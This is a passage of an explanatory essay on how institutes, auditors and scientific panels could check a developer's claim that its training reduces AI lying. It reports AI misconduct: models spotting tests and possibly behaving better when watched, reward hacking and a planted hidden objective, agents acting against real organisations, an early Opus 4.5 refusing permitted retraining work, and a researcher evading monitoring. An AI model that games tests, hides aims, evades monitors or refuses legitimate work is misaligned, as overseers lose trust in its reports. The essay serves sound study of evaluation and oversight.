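A lower rate is not necessarily better, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the institute could not read its reasoning, so we can conclude very little from the zero. Souly and colleagues therefore also showed each Claude model two records of work, one from a test and one from the institute's everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and asked which was the test.

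The institute studied how Claude Code communicates with its tools and built a close imitation. On everyday tasks, the models mostly did no better than guessing when telling it from the real thing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But on the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell the two apart. They often cited how sensitive the task was, so realistic tools would not have hidden the difference.

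Souly and colleagues argue that this second kind of awareness may do less harm than it seems. If a model suspects a test whenever the stakes are high, it should also suspect one in a real high-stakes job, and behave the same way in both. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on real jobs resembling the tests. A model that did high-stakes work every day might also stop suspecting a test, and earlier test results would then be out of date.

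The problem seems to be growing. All four models in the follow-up could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes the same trend across several developers' models, and reports that some models reason about how to respond to a test. This would invalidate A's result only if models behaved better because they recognised the test. An institute can check for that by comparing how often a model lies in runs where it mentions a test with how often it lies in runs where it doesn't. A large gap would be a warning, but finding no gap would be only mildly reassuring, because models may have recognised the test in some of the second group of runs without mentioning it.

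### When several institutes run the same test

Test results should not depend on which institute runs the test. The international network of institutes has checked several times whether they do, starting with a very easy case. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, on public questions with known answers.

When government institutes in Singapore, Britain and the United States tested AI on school arithmetic, they first got scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4% respectively (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The three teams shared their code and records and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and that their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

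On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the institutes' scores differed because they chose different prompts, not because of a bug. The American team spent extra time on its prompts, gave detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3 with plainer prompts. The gap of more than nine points between two competent institutes testing the same public model is larger than the whole effect A reported, a fall from 8% to under 1%. The comparison is a little unfair to the institutes, because they would give both copies of A's model the same prompts and some of the error would cancel. But B could reasonably ask to see the result under more than one set of prompts.

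*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested two open models in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for it. A third model and native speakers each graded whether the answers were acceptable. Their grades differed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, which the grading model marked as acceptable because of the warning.

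Some tasks also changed meaning from one country to another. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so copying the poem there would not infringe it. Developers in different countries could similarly disagree about what counts as deceiving a customer.

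In the third exercise, the tested models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, and disagreement between grading models and human graders grew. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used two grading models. One disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

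An error rate of that size would ruin A's experiment. If a grader mislabeled 15% of lies and 15% of honest answers, the measured rate of lying for a model that lies in 8% of tasks would be 0.08 × 0.85 + 0.92 × 0.15, or 20.6%. For a model that lies in 1% of tasks, it would be 15.7%, so an eightfold reduction would look like a reduction of about a quarter. A's example is a good choice in this respect, because a program can check whether the code failed, and the grader only has to decide whether the model reported success. Claims about flattery or misleading emphasis would be much harder to judge.

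The pass rates in this exercise also mix safety with competence. One model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%, but an agent failed some harmless tasks if it couldn't operate the tools. A clumsy agent could therefore get the same score as a dangerous one. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, once each, so Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

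The hacking half of the exercise was better suited to finding causes, because the British, Australian and EU teams changed one setting at a time. They ran two open models on two sets of challenges, ten times each. New prompts made no significant difference, and neither did removing a tool. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, mattered for one model but hardly at all for the other. The choice of challenge set had by far the biggest influence.

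This result is consistent with the first exercise, where prompts did matter, because the tasks and the changes to the prompts were different. It suggests that A and B should argue about the choice of tasks before anything else. They should also insist on repeated runs. On the easier set of 79 challenges, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, so the result of a single run would have depended partly on luck. About five runs per task were enough to remove most of the avoidable uncertainty.

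The network, now called NAAIMES, turned some of these lessons into its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). In it, the network asks testers to define what they are measuring before they start, check automatic grading against human judgment on a representative sample, and record every change they make to a test. This would help A and B. However, the guidance doesn't cover testing propensity, testing agents, writing new tests or interpreting results. A's claim is about an agent's propensity, testing it requires new tests, and people will certainly disagree about how to interpret the results. The network's members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which reports on their meeting in Seoul.

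### Do the institutes have the people?

UK AISI has expertise in testing finished models. Its imitation of Claude Code was good enough that Anthropic's own models could barely distinguish it from the original, and few companies could have built a better one. UK AISI has also worked on training, and lists a 2025 study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data.

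The institutes also make mistakes, and one was serious. In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 hacking exercise, described in the previous section, 10 of 122 runs led to unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Developers have had similar accidents, so this is weak evidence that the institute is worse at testing than they are. It does show that testing agents safely is now a difficult engineering problem in itself. The institute ran its later test of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation.

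An institute can borrow experts from other government agencies for some subjects. In the o1 test, hacking specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the model's transcripts alongside the US institute's own experts. Governments have employed such specialists for decades, but they have no comparable group of people who know how to train a large model to be honest, because nearly all of that work happens at a few companies.

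Developers also have much more money than the government institutes. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, and in 2024 Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the American one. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of chip time to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model from the network's first exercise, which would cost about $62 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. These figures are old, and developers' spending on training has grown a great deal since. Developers can also offer engineers shares in the company, which a government department can't match.

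An institute would not need to repeat all of that training to check A's method. Developers usually apply alignment techniques late, when the model already has most of its abilities, and this stage takes much less computing. But training a model, even at this stage, is a different kind of work from testing one.

| | Testing A's finished model | Rerunning A's training method |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The finished version, through an ordinary connection | The version A had just before it applied the method |
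| Data | New test tasks | A's training tasks and its rules for scoring answers |
| Chips for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | None if A runs the model; about 11 to hold it otherwise | About 81 just to hold it during training, and more to train at a useful speed |
| Staff | People who can write tasks, run agents and read transcripts | Engineers who have trained models of that size |
| Typical mistake | The tasks don't resemble real use | A small bug weakens the method and nobody notices |

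The chip numbers depend on how much memory the model needs. When the model is only answering questions, each of its 405 billion parameters takes two bytes, for a total of about 810 gigabytes. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6,500 gigabytes, because the computer also has to store the corrections it is making and a running history of them. A typical chip in 2024 held 80 gigabytes. These figures are for a single copy of the model, and the institute would need several.

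An institute with enough money could rent the chips, but the bug is a harder problem. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. If the adjustments are slightly too large or the scores slightly wrong, the model may learn the wrong thing or nothing at all, and the program won't report an error. If the institute then found no effect, A could blame bad training, just as it could if B had done the work, and sometimes A would be right.

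Hiring from developers is the most direct remedy, because someone who has trained large models will recognise a failing training run much sooner than someone who has only read about training. Secondment, in which a developer lends an employee for a fixed period, is cheaper and keeps the institute's knowledge current. For this dispute, an engineer from A would be the most useful person to borrow, but B probably wouldn't accept them as neutral. An engineer from a third developer would be a better choice, though that developer might also have to pay for A's method if it won approval. (A later section discusses whether such staff bias an institute's judgment.) I expect hiring to help more than secondment here, but neither gives the institute the earlier version of A's model or A's training data.

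Trying the method on a small open model would take far fewer chips, and B could repeat the whole experiment. If the method failed, A could answer that it only works on more capable models, and if it succeeded, B could worry that more capable models would learn to get around it. Small models would still be worth testing first, since a method that works on several unrelated ones is less likely to depend on a quirk of A's training.

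### Where the specialists disagree

Even if the institute solved all of this and hired the best people in the field, those experts might disagree about what they had found.

Anthropic and the UK institute had a disagreement of this sort over the Claude Mythos 5 incident. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they were being tested. Both organisations have expert staff and studied the same incident, but they could not settle this question. It also divides A and B, and it arose in the 2025 joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research.

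Specialists can also disagree about which behaviour they want. When the early Opus 4.5 declined to help retrain a model like itself and said that people should supervise such work, some researchers would call that a failure to follow instructions and others proper caution. The UK institute describes the later drop in refusals as an improvement. That is defensible, since safety research has to get done, but it is a value judgment that counting refusals cannot settle. A's narrower claim mostly avoids this problem, because hardly anyone thinks a model should report that broken code works.

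Disagreement about causes is easier to resolve than disagreement about values, because an experiment could in principle settle it. The institute could train matching copies of a model with and without A's method, measure how often each recognises a test, and see whether the treated copies still lie less when they show no sign of recognising one. It might also adjust the copies internally to make them less likely to suspect a test, then count the lies again. That would require access to the internals of A's models, which a developer's ordinary customers don't have.

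## What outside examiners are allowed to see

A customer of developer A can send its model a task and read the answer, which researchers call black-box access. Comparing matching copies of the model, trained with and without A's method, would require copies that A has never sold. Adjusting those copies internally would require white-box access, permission to inspect a model's parameters and computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued for giving examiners more access than customers get. At the time, outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on questions and answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) reported that in December 2025 most evaluators still had the same access as the public.

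### What each kind of access can check

Through the public interface, an examiner can test whether A's model lies in at most 1% of tasks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. This access also suits B, which could repeat the test as a customer. But the examiner never sees the untreated copy, so can't measure how much the method reduced lying. A might also run a filter that removes false reports before customers see them, which would make the model look honest however A had trained it.

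To rule that out, the examiner needs the model without its filters, along with the untreated copy. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors several versions of a model, and the ability to turn its filters on and off, even in their least demanding kind of audit. With this access the examiner could check whether lying drops as promised, but would have to take A's word that the two copies differ only in whether the method was applied.

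Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers may see only a summary. The full record helps to show whether a model knew that its code had failed. A model that notes the failure in its reasoning and then reports success has lied, while one that never notes it may only have been careless. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. However, a model may act on something it hasn't written down, and if the developer had penalised dishonest-looking reasoning during training, the absence of such reasoning would be very weak evidence that the model was honest.

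Fine-tuning is a further round of training on new examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An examiner could fine-tune A's treated copy on examples of lying and count how many it takes to bring back the old rate of lying. If twenty are enough, the method probably suppressed the habit without removing it. The examiner would need to run the same test on other models for comparison, because enough examples will teach almost any model to lie. A could allow this without handing over the model's parameters, as OpenAI has done by selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through its API.

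White-box access lets the examiner search for lies more systematically. A computer can calculate which small changes to an input would make a lie more likely, apply them, and repeat. It can also alter the model's intermediate computations, which may expose failures that nobody has found a prompt to trigger. The examiner can also train a probe, a small program that tries to detect one fact from the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model suspected of pandering to its users' politics. If no probe could tell from the internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of neutral answers. For A's model, the most useful probe would look for signs that the model is treating its task as a test. A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove much by itself, since a better one might succeed.

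B's first objection was that A's test tasks might resemble its training tasks, and an examiner would need the training data to check this. With the data and the scoring rules, the examiner could also tell whether A rewarded honesty or only certain wording. Casper and colleagues point out that examiners can judge an attempted fix much better if they have the data used for it and the model's parameters from before and after, which is nearly everything B would ask for.

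Internal documents and interviews can show how many times A tried. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best scorer. A's training logs or engineers could show whether A had done something similar. Access to a company's systems also lets examiners test the safeguards around a model. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, as they could cover a model's reasoning.

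### Four teams and a hidden aim

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases without revealing why. The model also exploited the remaining biases, which were described in the documents but which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

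The teams had three days and knew nothing about the aim or the training. Three of them could inspect the model's parameters and search its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams tried to provoke the model into revealing the aim, searched the data for suspicious documents, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

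The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument but is weak evidence for it. Only one of the four teams worked without the extra access, so if access made no difference and one team was going to fail for some other reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. That team also lacked both the parameters and the data, so the trial can't show which mattered more. I would guess the data, because the researchers had planted the aim through documents that a team could search for. If a model picked up an aim by accident, the data might contain nothing so obvious.

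METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) makes a similar criticism of this trial and a related one. METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, caught behaviour that was so broad, common and easy to trigger. It was unsure whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misalignment, and thought the trials gave little evidence about that. An examiner of A's method would have the same worry, since lies about failed code are easy to trigger and A's model might also tell lies that are harder to trigger.

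### How much access is enough

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time | Main access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with its reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
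| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs and data; safety cases; interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' internals; all training data; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

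A and B disagree about one method, so an examiner could study that method closely and ignore most of the company. Rerunning A's tests and checking whether A published only favourable results would both be AAL-2 work. But B may suspect that A is misleading everyone on purpose. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and in January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible.

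They also say that an AAL-3 audit would leave doubt about unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. These weaknesses matter more for A's claim than the risk of fraud does. An examiner could read every document A has and still not know whether the model behaves honestly when it sees no sign of a test, because A may not know either.

### METR's review of Anthropic's report

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. The report is about whether the company's models might take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible.

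METR worked on the review from 20 August to late October 2025. It saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by a separate Anthropic team, samples from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomous Claude Opus 4 was. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgment would depend on, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing down deceptive reasoning.

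In its first reply to the checklist, Anthropic said its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic might not have noticed the mistake if METR hadn't asked, and no test through the public interface would have settled the question.

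Anthropic cut some technical details from the public version, such as how it filters training data, and asked METR to comment publicly on whether the cuts were justified. METR found the cuts small and clearly marked, and agreed that the missing details could help competitors or people planning misuse. But METR's own conclusions relied on cut material about differences in ability between Anthropic's models, so it asked Anthropic to add a summary of that material, and Anthropic did.

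METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad aim, or recognising a test, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. If so, Anthropic's alignment tests were less reliable than the company thought. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

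An earlier draft of the review listed 23 disagreements, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, partly because Anthropic had since improved its report. That is good for safety, but it would be a mixed result for B, because the examiner would have helped A strengthen the argument it was judging.

METR's access had gaps, too. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the answers. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models. A developer determined to mislead METR probably could have.

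METR has since had similar access for other reviews. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could check the 2025 review for confidential information before publication, but it changed nothing. Several companies took part in a later pilot, and they had no right to approve METR's industry-wide text, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR adds that even this pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

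### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

METR saw all of this because Anthropic chose to show it. Government institutes also mostly depend on developers' goodwill. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with two developers as voluntary.

A developer's goodwill matters a lot when the dispute is about a training method, because an examiner needs engineers to explain their code and failed attempts. A developer acting under compulsion could hand over every file and explain nothing. Anthropic describes daily contact with the British and American institutes during critical phases of their work. But a developer that volunteers can decide what to leave out. If it offered the model trained with the method and withheld the one trained without it, the examiner could complain but couldn't force its release.

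Unlike METR, which had no power to penalise Anthropic, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the company is obeying the AI Act when the information already gathered is insufficient. A company also risks a fine if it supplies incomplete or misleading information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

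The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission may demand a model's parameters and source code, access to the computers that run it, and permission to change the model's state during a conversation. It may ask for everything that the company's own employees can use. It can also make the company turn off its logs so that it can't find out which tasks the examiners used. These formal powers go beyond the access that any voluntary examiner is known to have received.

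The AI Office first used these powers in October 2026, when it sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked into outside organisations over the summer. The requests did not concern an alignment technique. Citing Euronews, Constantin writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. In early December, Cyprus News Agency relayed a Bloomberg report that the two companies would probably face EU investigations (*Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026).

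The companies may be able to rely on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the companies' internal tests out of the Commission's reach, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) also keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the law, which might help the Commission, although the drafters probably meant planned trials.

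The exemption could matter a great deal for A and B. A would sell the treated model but have no reason to sell the untreated copy or the other models it trained along the way. Under a broad reading of the exemption, the Commission could examine the model A released but not the ones needed for comparison.

### Secrets that B can't check

An examiner who sees more of A's secrets can usually publish less. METR is not allowed to release Anthropic's answers to its checklist, so a reader has to trust METR's account of them. The Commission must likewise protect business secrets in its proceedings. If the examiner reported that A's training data looked sound, B, the party that needs convincing, would have no way to check.

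The Commission's regulation contains a partial solution. A company that the Commission accuses of breaking the Act can name outside lawyers and technical experts to read confidential documents in the file. They may not work for the company or tell it what they have read. If they later join it or one of its competitors, up to three years after the investigation ends, they must report this. B has no such right in a case against A, but the two could copy the arrangement by contract. Experts chosen by B would read A's training records and tell B only whether they agreed with the examiner. B would still have to rely on the experts' word, but it would at least have chosen them itself.

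Another option, which Casper and colleagues suggest, is to let examiners work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. They argue that employees may be a bigger risk to the developer's secrets than auditors, because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers. Remote examiners could write their tests against a mock version of the model and have A run them on the real one. Remote access still carries some risk, because some measurements of a model's internal activity would let a clever examiner reconstruct its parameters. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars, so A has good reason to be careful. Secure rooms and remote connections protect A well, but they don't give B anything more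 to check.

The examiner also has to keep its test tasks secret, because if A saw them it could train on them, perhaps by accident. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a section of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. A and the examiner each check that this fingerprint matches the program they agreed on. If it does, A uploads its model, the examiner uploads the tasks, and both approve the code. The enclave then runs the test, sends out the results and shuts down.

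The non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal that used nothing secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tasks. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time.

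In 2026, Google let outside examiners test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a pilot announced that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). One test used tasks from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test with its own private prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers, and the examiners could not see the model's parameters. The technical report gives no safety scores, so the pilot shows only that the procedure can work with one small commercial model.

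The pilot also required a good deal of trust. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and its services also verified the fingerprint. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that outsiders could inspect, and AVERI accepted that. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A and B could avoid the first problem by renting computers from a company with no stake in either of them.

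An enclave would remove the suspicion that A had trained on the examiner's tasks. It would not address evaluation awareness, because the model still reads the tasks. The fingerprint also does not prove that the model A uploaded is the one it sells, but an examiner could check that by comparing the uploaded model's answers with those from the public interface. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software in its own evaluations, which should show how well the approach works outside Google.

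An outside examiner would learn much more if a secure enclave ran the developer's training method as well as the finished model. The developer could upload its data and training recipe, and the enclave could train one copy with the method and one without. The examiner could then test both copies without seeing how they were made. Nobody has tried this with a leading model. Google's pilot used a single chip, which is far too little computing power to train a large model. Trask, Messing and colleagues say their next goal is enclaves that span many machines, but so far only for testing models.

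## How scientific panels reach agreed findings

A scientific panel runs no tests, so it can work without anything from developer A, whereas every examiner described so far needs at least a working model. Its members read other people's research and try to agree on what conclusions it supports. The IPCC has worked this way on climate change since 1988, and most proposals for an AI panel use it as their starting point.

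### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's members are governments, and IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure they have adopted for writing reports. Invited experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The governments then decide whether they want the report and set its scope, schedule and budget, so they can shape the contents before anyone has picked the authors. On an AI panel, this stage would determine whether training against deception gets its own chapter or only a brief mention.

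Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts. An elected bureau chooses the authors from these lists and from other people known for their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and a mix of newcomers and people who have written for the IPCC before.

IPCC authors write a first draft, which outside experts normally have eight weeks to review. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks to review a second draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors have considered every substantial comment. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. This would help B, because if the authors dismissed its objection to A's method, anyone could look up why.

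Scientists don't have to be unanimous. The authors must record any scientifically valid view that they can't reconcile with the consensus.

Governments have the final say on the summary for policymakers, the part that most people read. They meet to approve it line by line, and consult the lead authors on whether the wording still matches the chapters. The chapters need only "acceptance", which means that governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through every line. After acceptance, the authors may change a chapter only to make minor edits or to bring it into line with the approved summary.

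### Confidence and likelihood

The three working groups in the IPCC's 2007 assessment expressed uncertainty in different and sometimes inconsistent ways. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave authors a common vocabulary with two scales that readers easily confuse.

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings by judgment, without a formula, into a level of confidence from very low to very high. "High confidence" does not correspond to a numerical probability such as 80%.

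Likelihood is a probability range for an outcome. "Virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "unlikely" 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Authors need a quantitative basis for these terms, such as statistics, a model or a formal survey of experts. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

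Confidence in a finding is separate from the likelihood of the outcome it describes. For example, we can have very high confidence that a coin is about as likely as not to land heads. A single badly run experiment might suggest that some outcome is very likely, but that finding would deserve low confidence.

Suppose A's approach catches on, and a few years later six studies have tested similar training methods, each on a different developer's model. Developers that use the methods ran five of the studies, and an outside laboratory ran the sixth on an open model. In all six, the treated copies lied less on programming tasks, by between a third and nine tenths. Only one study looked at real use, and specialists disagree about what it found. A panel following the guidance note might rate four hypothetical findings as follows.

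| Invented finding | Evidence | Agreement | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| This kind of training lowers measured lying on programming tasks | Medium: six studies, one of them independent | High | Medium confidence |
| It lowers lying in real use | Limited: one study | Low | "Limited evidence, low agreement", with no confidence level |
| If models can't tell tests from real use, the measured fall carries over to real use | Medium | High | Medium confidence |
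| Current models can't tell tests from real use | Medium, and mostly against | Medium | Low confidence, with the reasons explained |

In the second row, evidence is limited and agreement is low, so the authors report just that and may not give a confidence level, not even "very low". The last two rows follow the note's advice to consider rating a conditional finding separately from its condition. A and B would probably both accept the third row. Their disagreement is about the fourth, and a panel could save them a lot of argument by making this clear.

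None of the four findings has a likelihood attached. B would like one, to know whether the training is likely to work on its own model. If the six models were a random sample, six successes out of six would put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%, which is below the 66% needed for "likely". Eight out of eight would be enough for "likely", but "very likely" would take 29 out of 29, and there aren't 29 leading developers. The sample isn't random either, because developers have little reason to publish methods that failed. The panel could survey experts instead, but many of them work for A, B or their competitors.

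Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each author write down a judgment before the discussion starts. Experts also tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding a system properly. This second tendency worries me more on an AI panel, because specialists who use similar tests could agree with each other and miss the same problems.

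### What approval does to the text

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on ways to limit climate change. They removed figures that showed emissions for countries grouped by income, a grouping that could have affected who was expected to cut emissions under a future treaty. The figures stayed in the underlying report. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). In his account, governments would approve the summary's section on international cooperation only after almost three quarters of its text had been removed.

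Both cases involve deletion. It is much harder for a government to insert something false, because the authors are in the room and can point to the chapters. An approved summary is therefore probably reliable in what it includes but a poor guide to what the authors thought important. If an AI panel worked the same way, the government of A's home country could get a sentence about the weaknesses of A's method cut without having to dispute it.

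Scientists may also lean towards caution without any influence from governments. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier projections with later observations and found that climate scientists had underestimated important changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They attribute this to professional norms such as restraint and scepticism, which make a dramatic claim feel less scientific than a modest one. The 2007 assessment, for example, projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the scientists could not estimate them reliably.

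The evidence comes from one field and a limited set of cases, so panels on AI may not lean the same way. It's also unclear which finding about A's method would count as cautious. A panel that feared endorsing a useless technique would say it didn't know whether the training worked, which would suit B. One more worried about causing alarm might be slow to say that the standard tests miss deception, which would suit A.

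Governments seem to find it harder to reject a text that their own delegates approved line by line, as defenders of the process argue, but approval doesn't bind them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" that report. The refusal was awkward for them partly because they had approved the summary.

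The equivalent for companies A and B would be to give both a say over the wording. B's approval might make a weak sentence more useful than a strong one it had never seen. But each company could also strike out anything unfavorable to it, which might leave only a sentence that neither had ever disputed.

### A report that governments don't approve

The International AI Safety Report has no such approval session. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. The lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, work under him with a team of more than 30. Outside specialists review early drafts. A panel of advisers nominated by governments and international organisations reviews a later draft, as do a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The companies that reviewed the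 second edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The writers had full discretion over the content, and the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback. If A and B were both among the reviewers, each could send comments, but neither could remove a sentence. The report therefore avoids what happened in Berlin. But it carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so no government has to disown anything in it.

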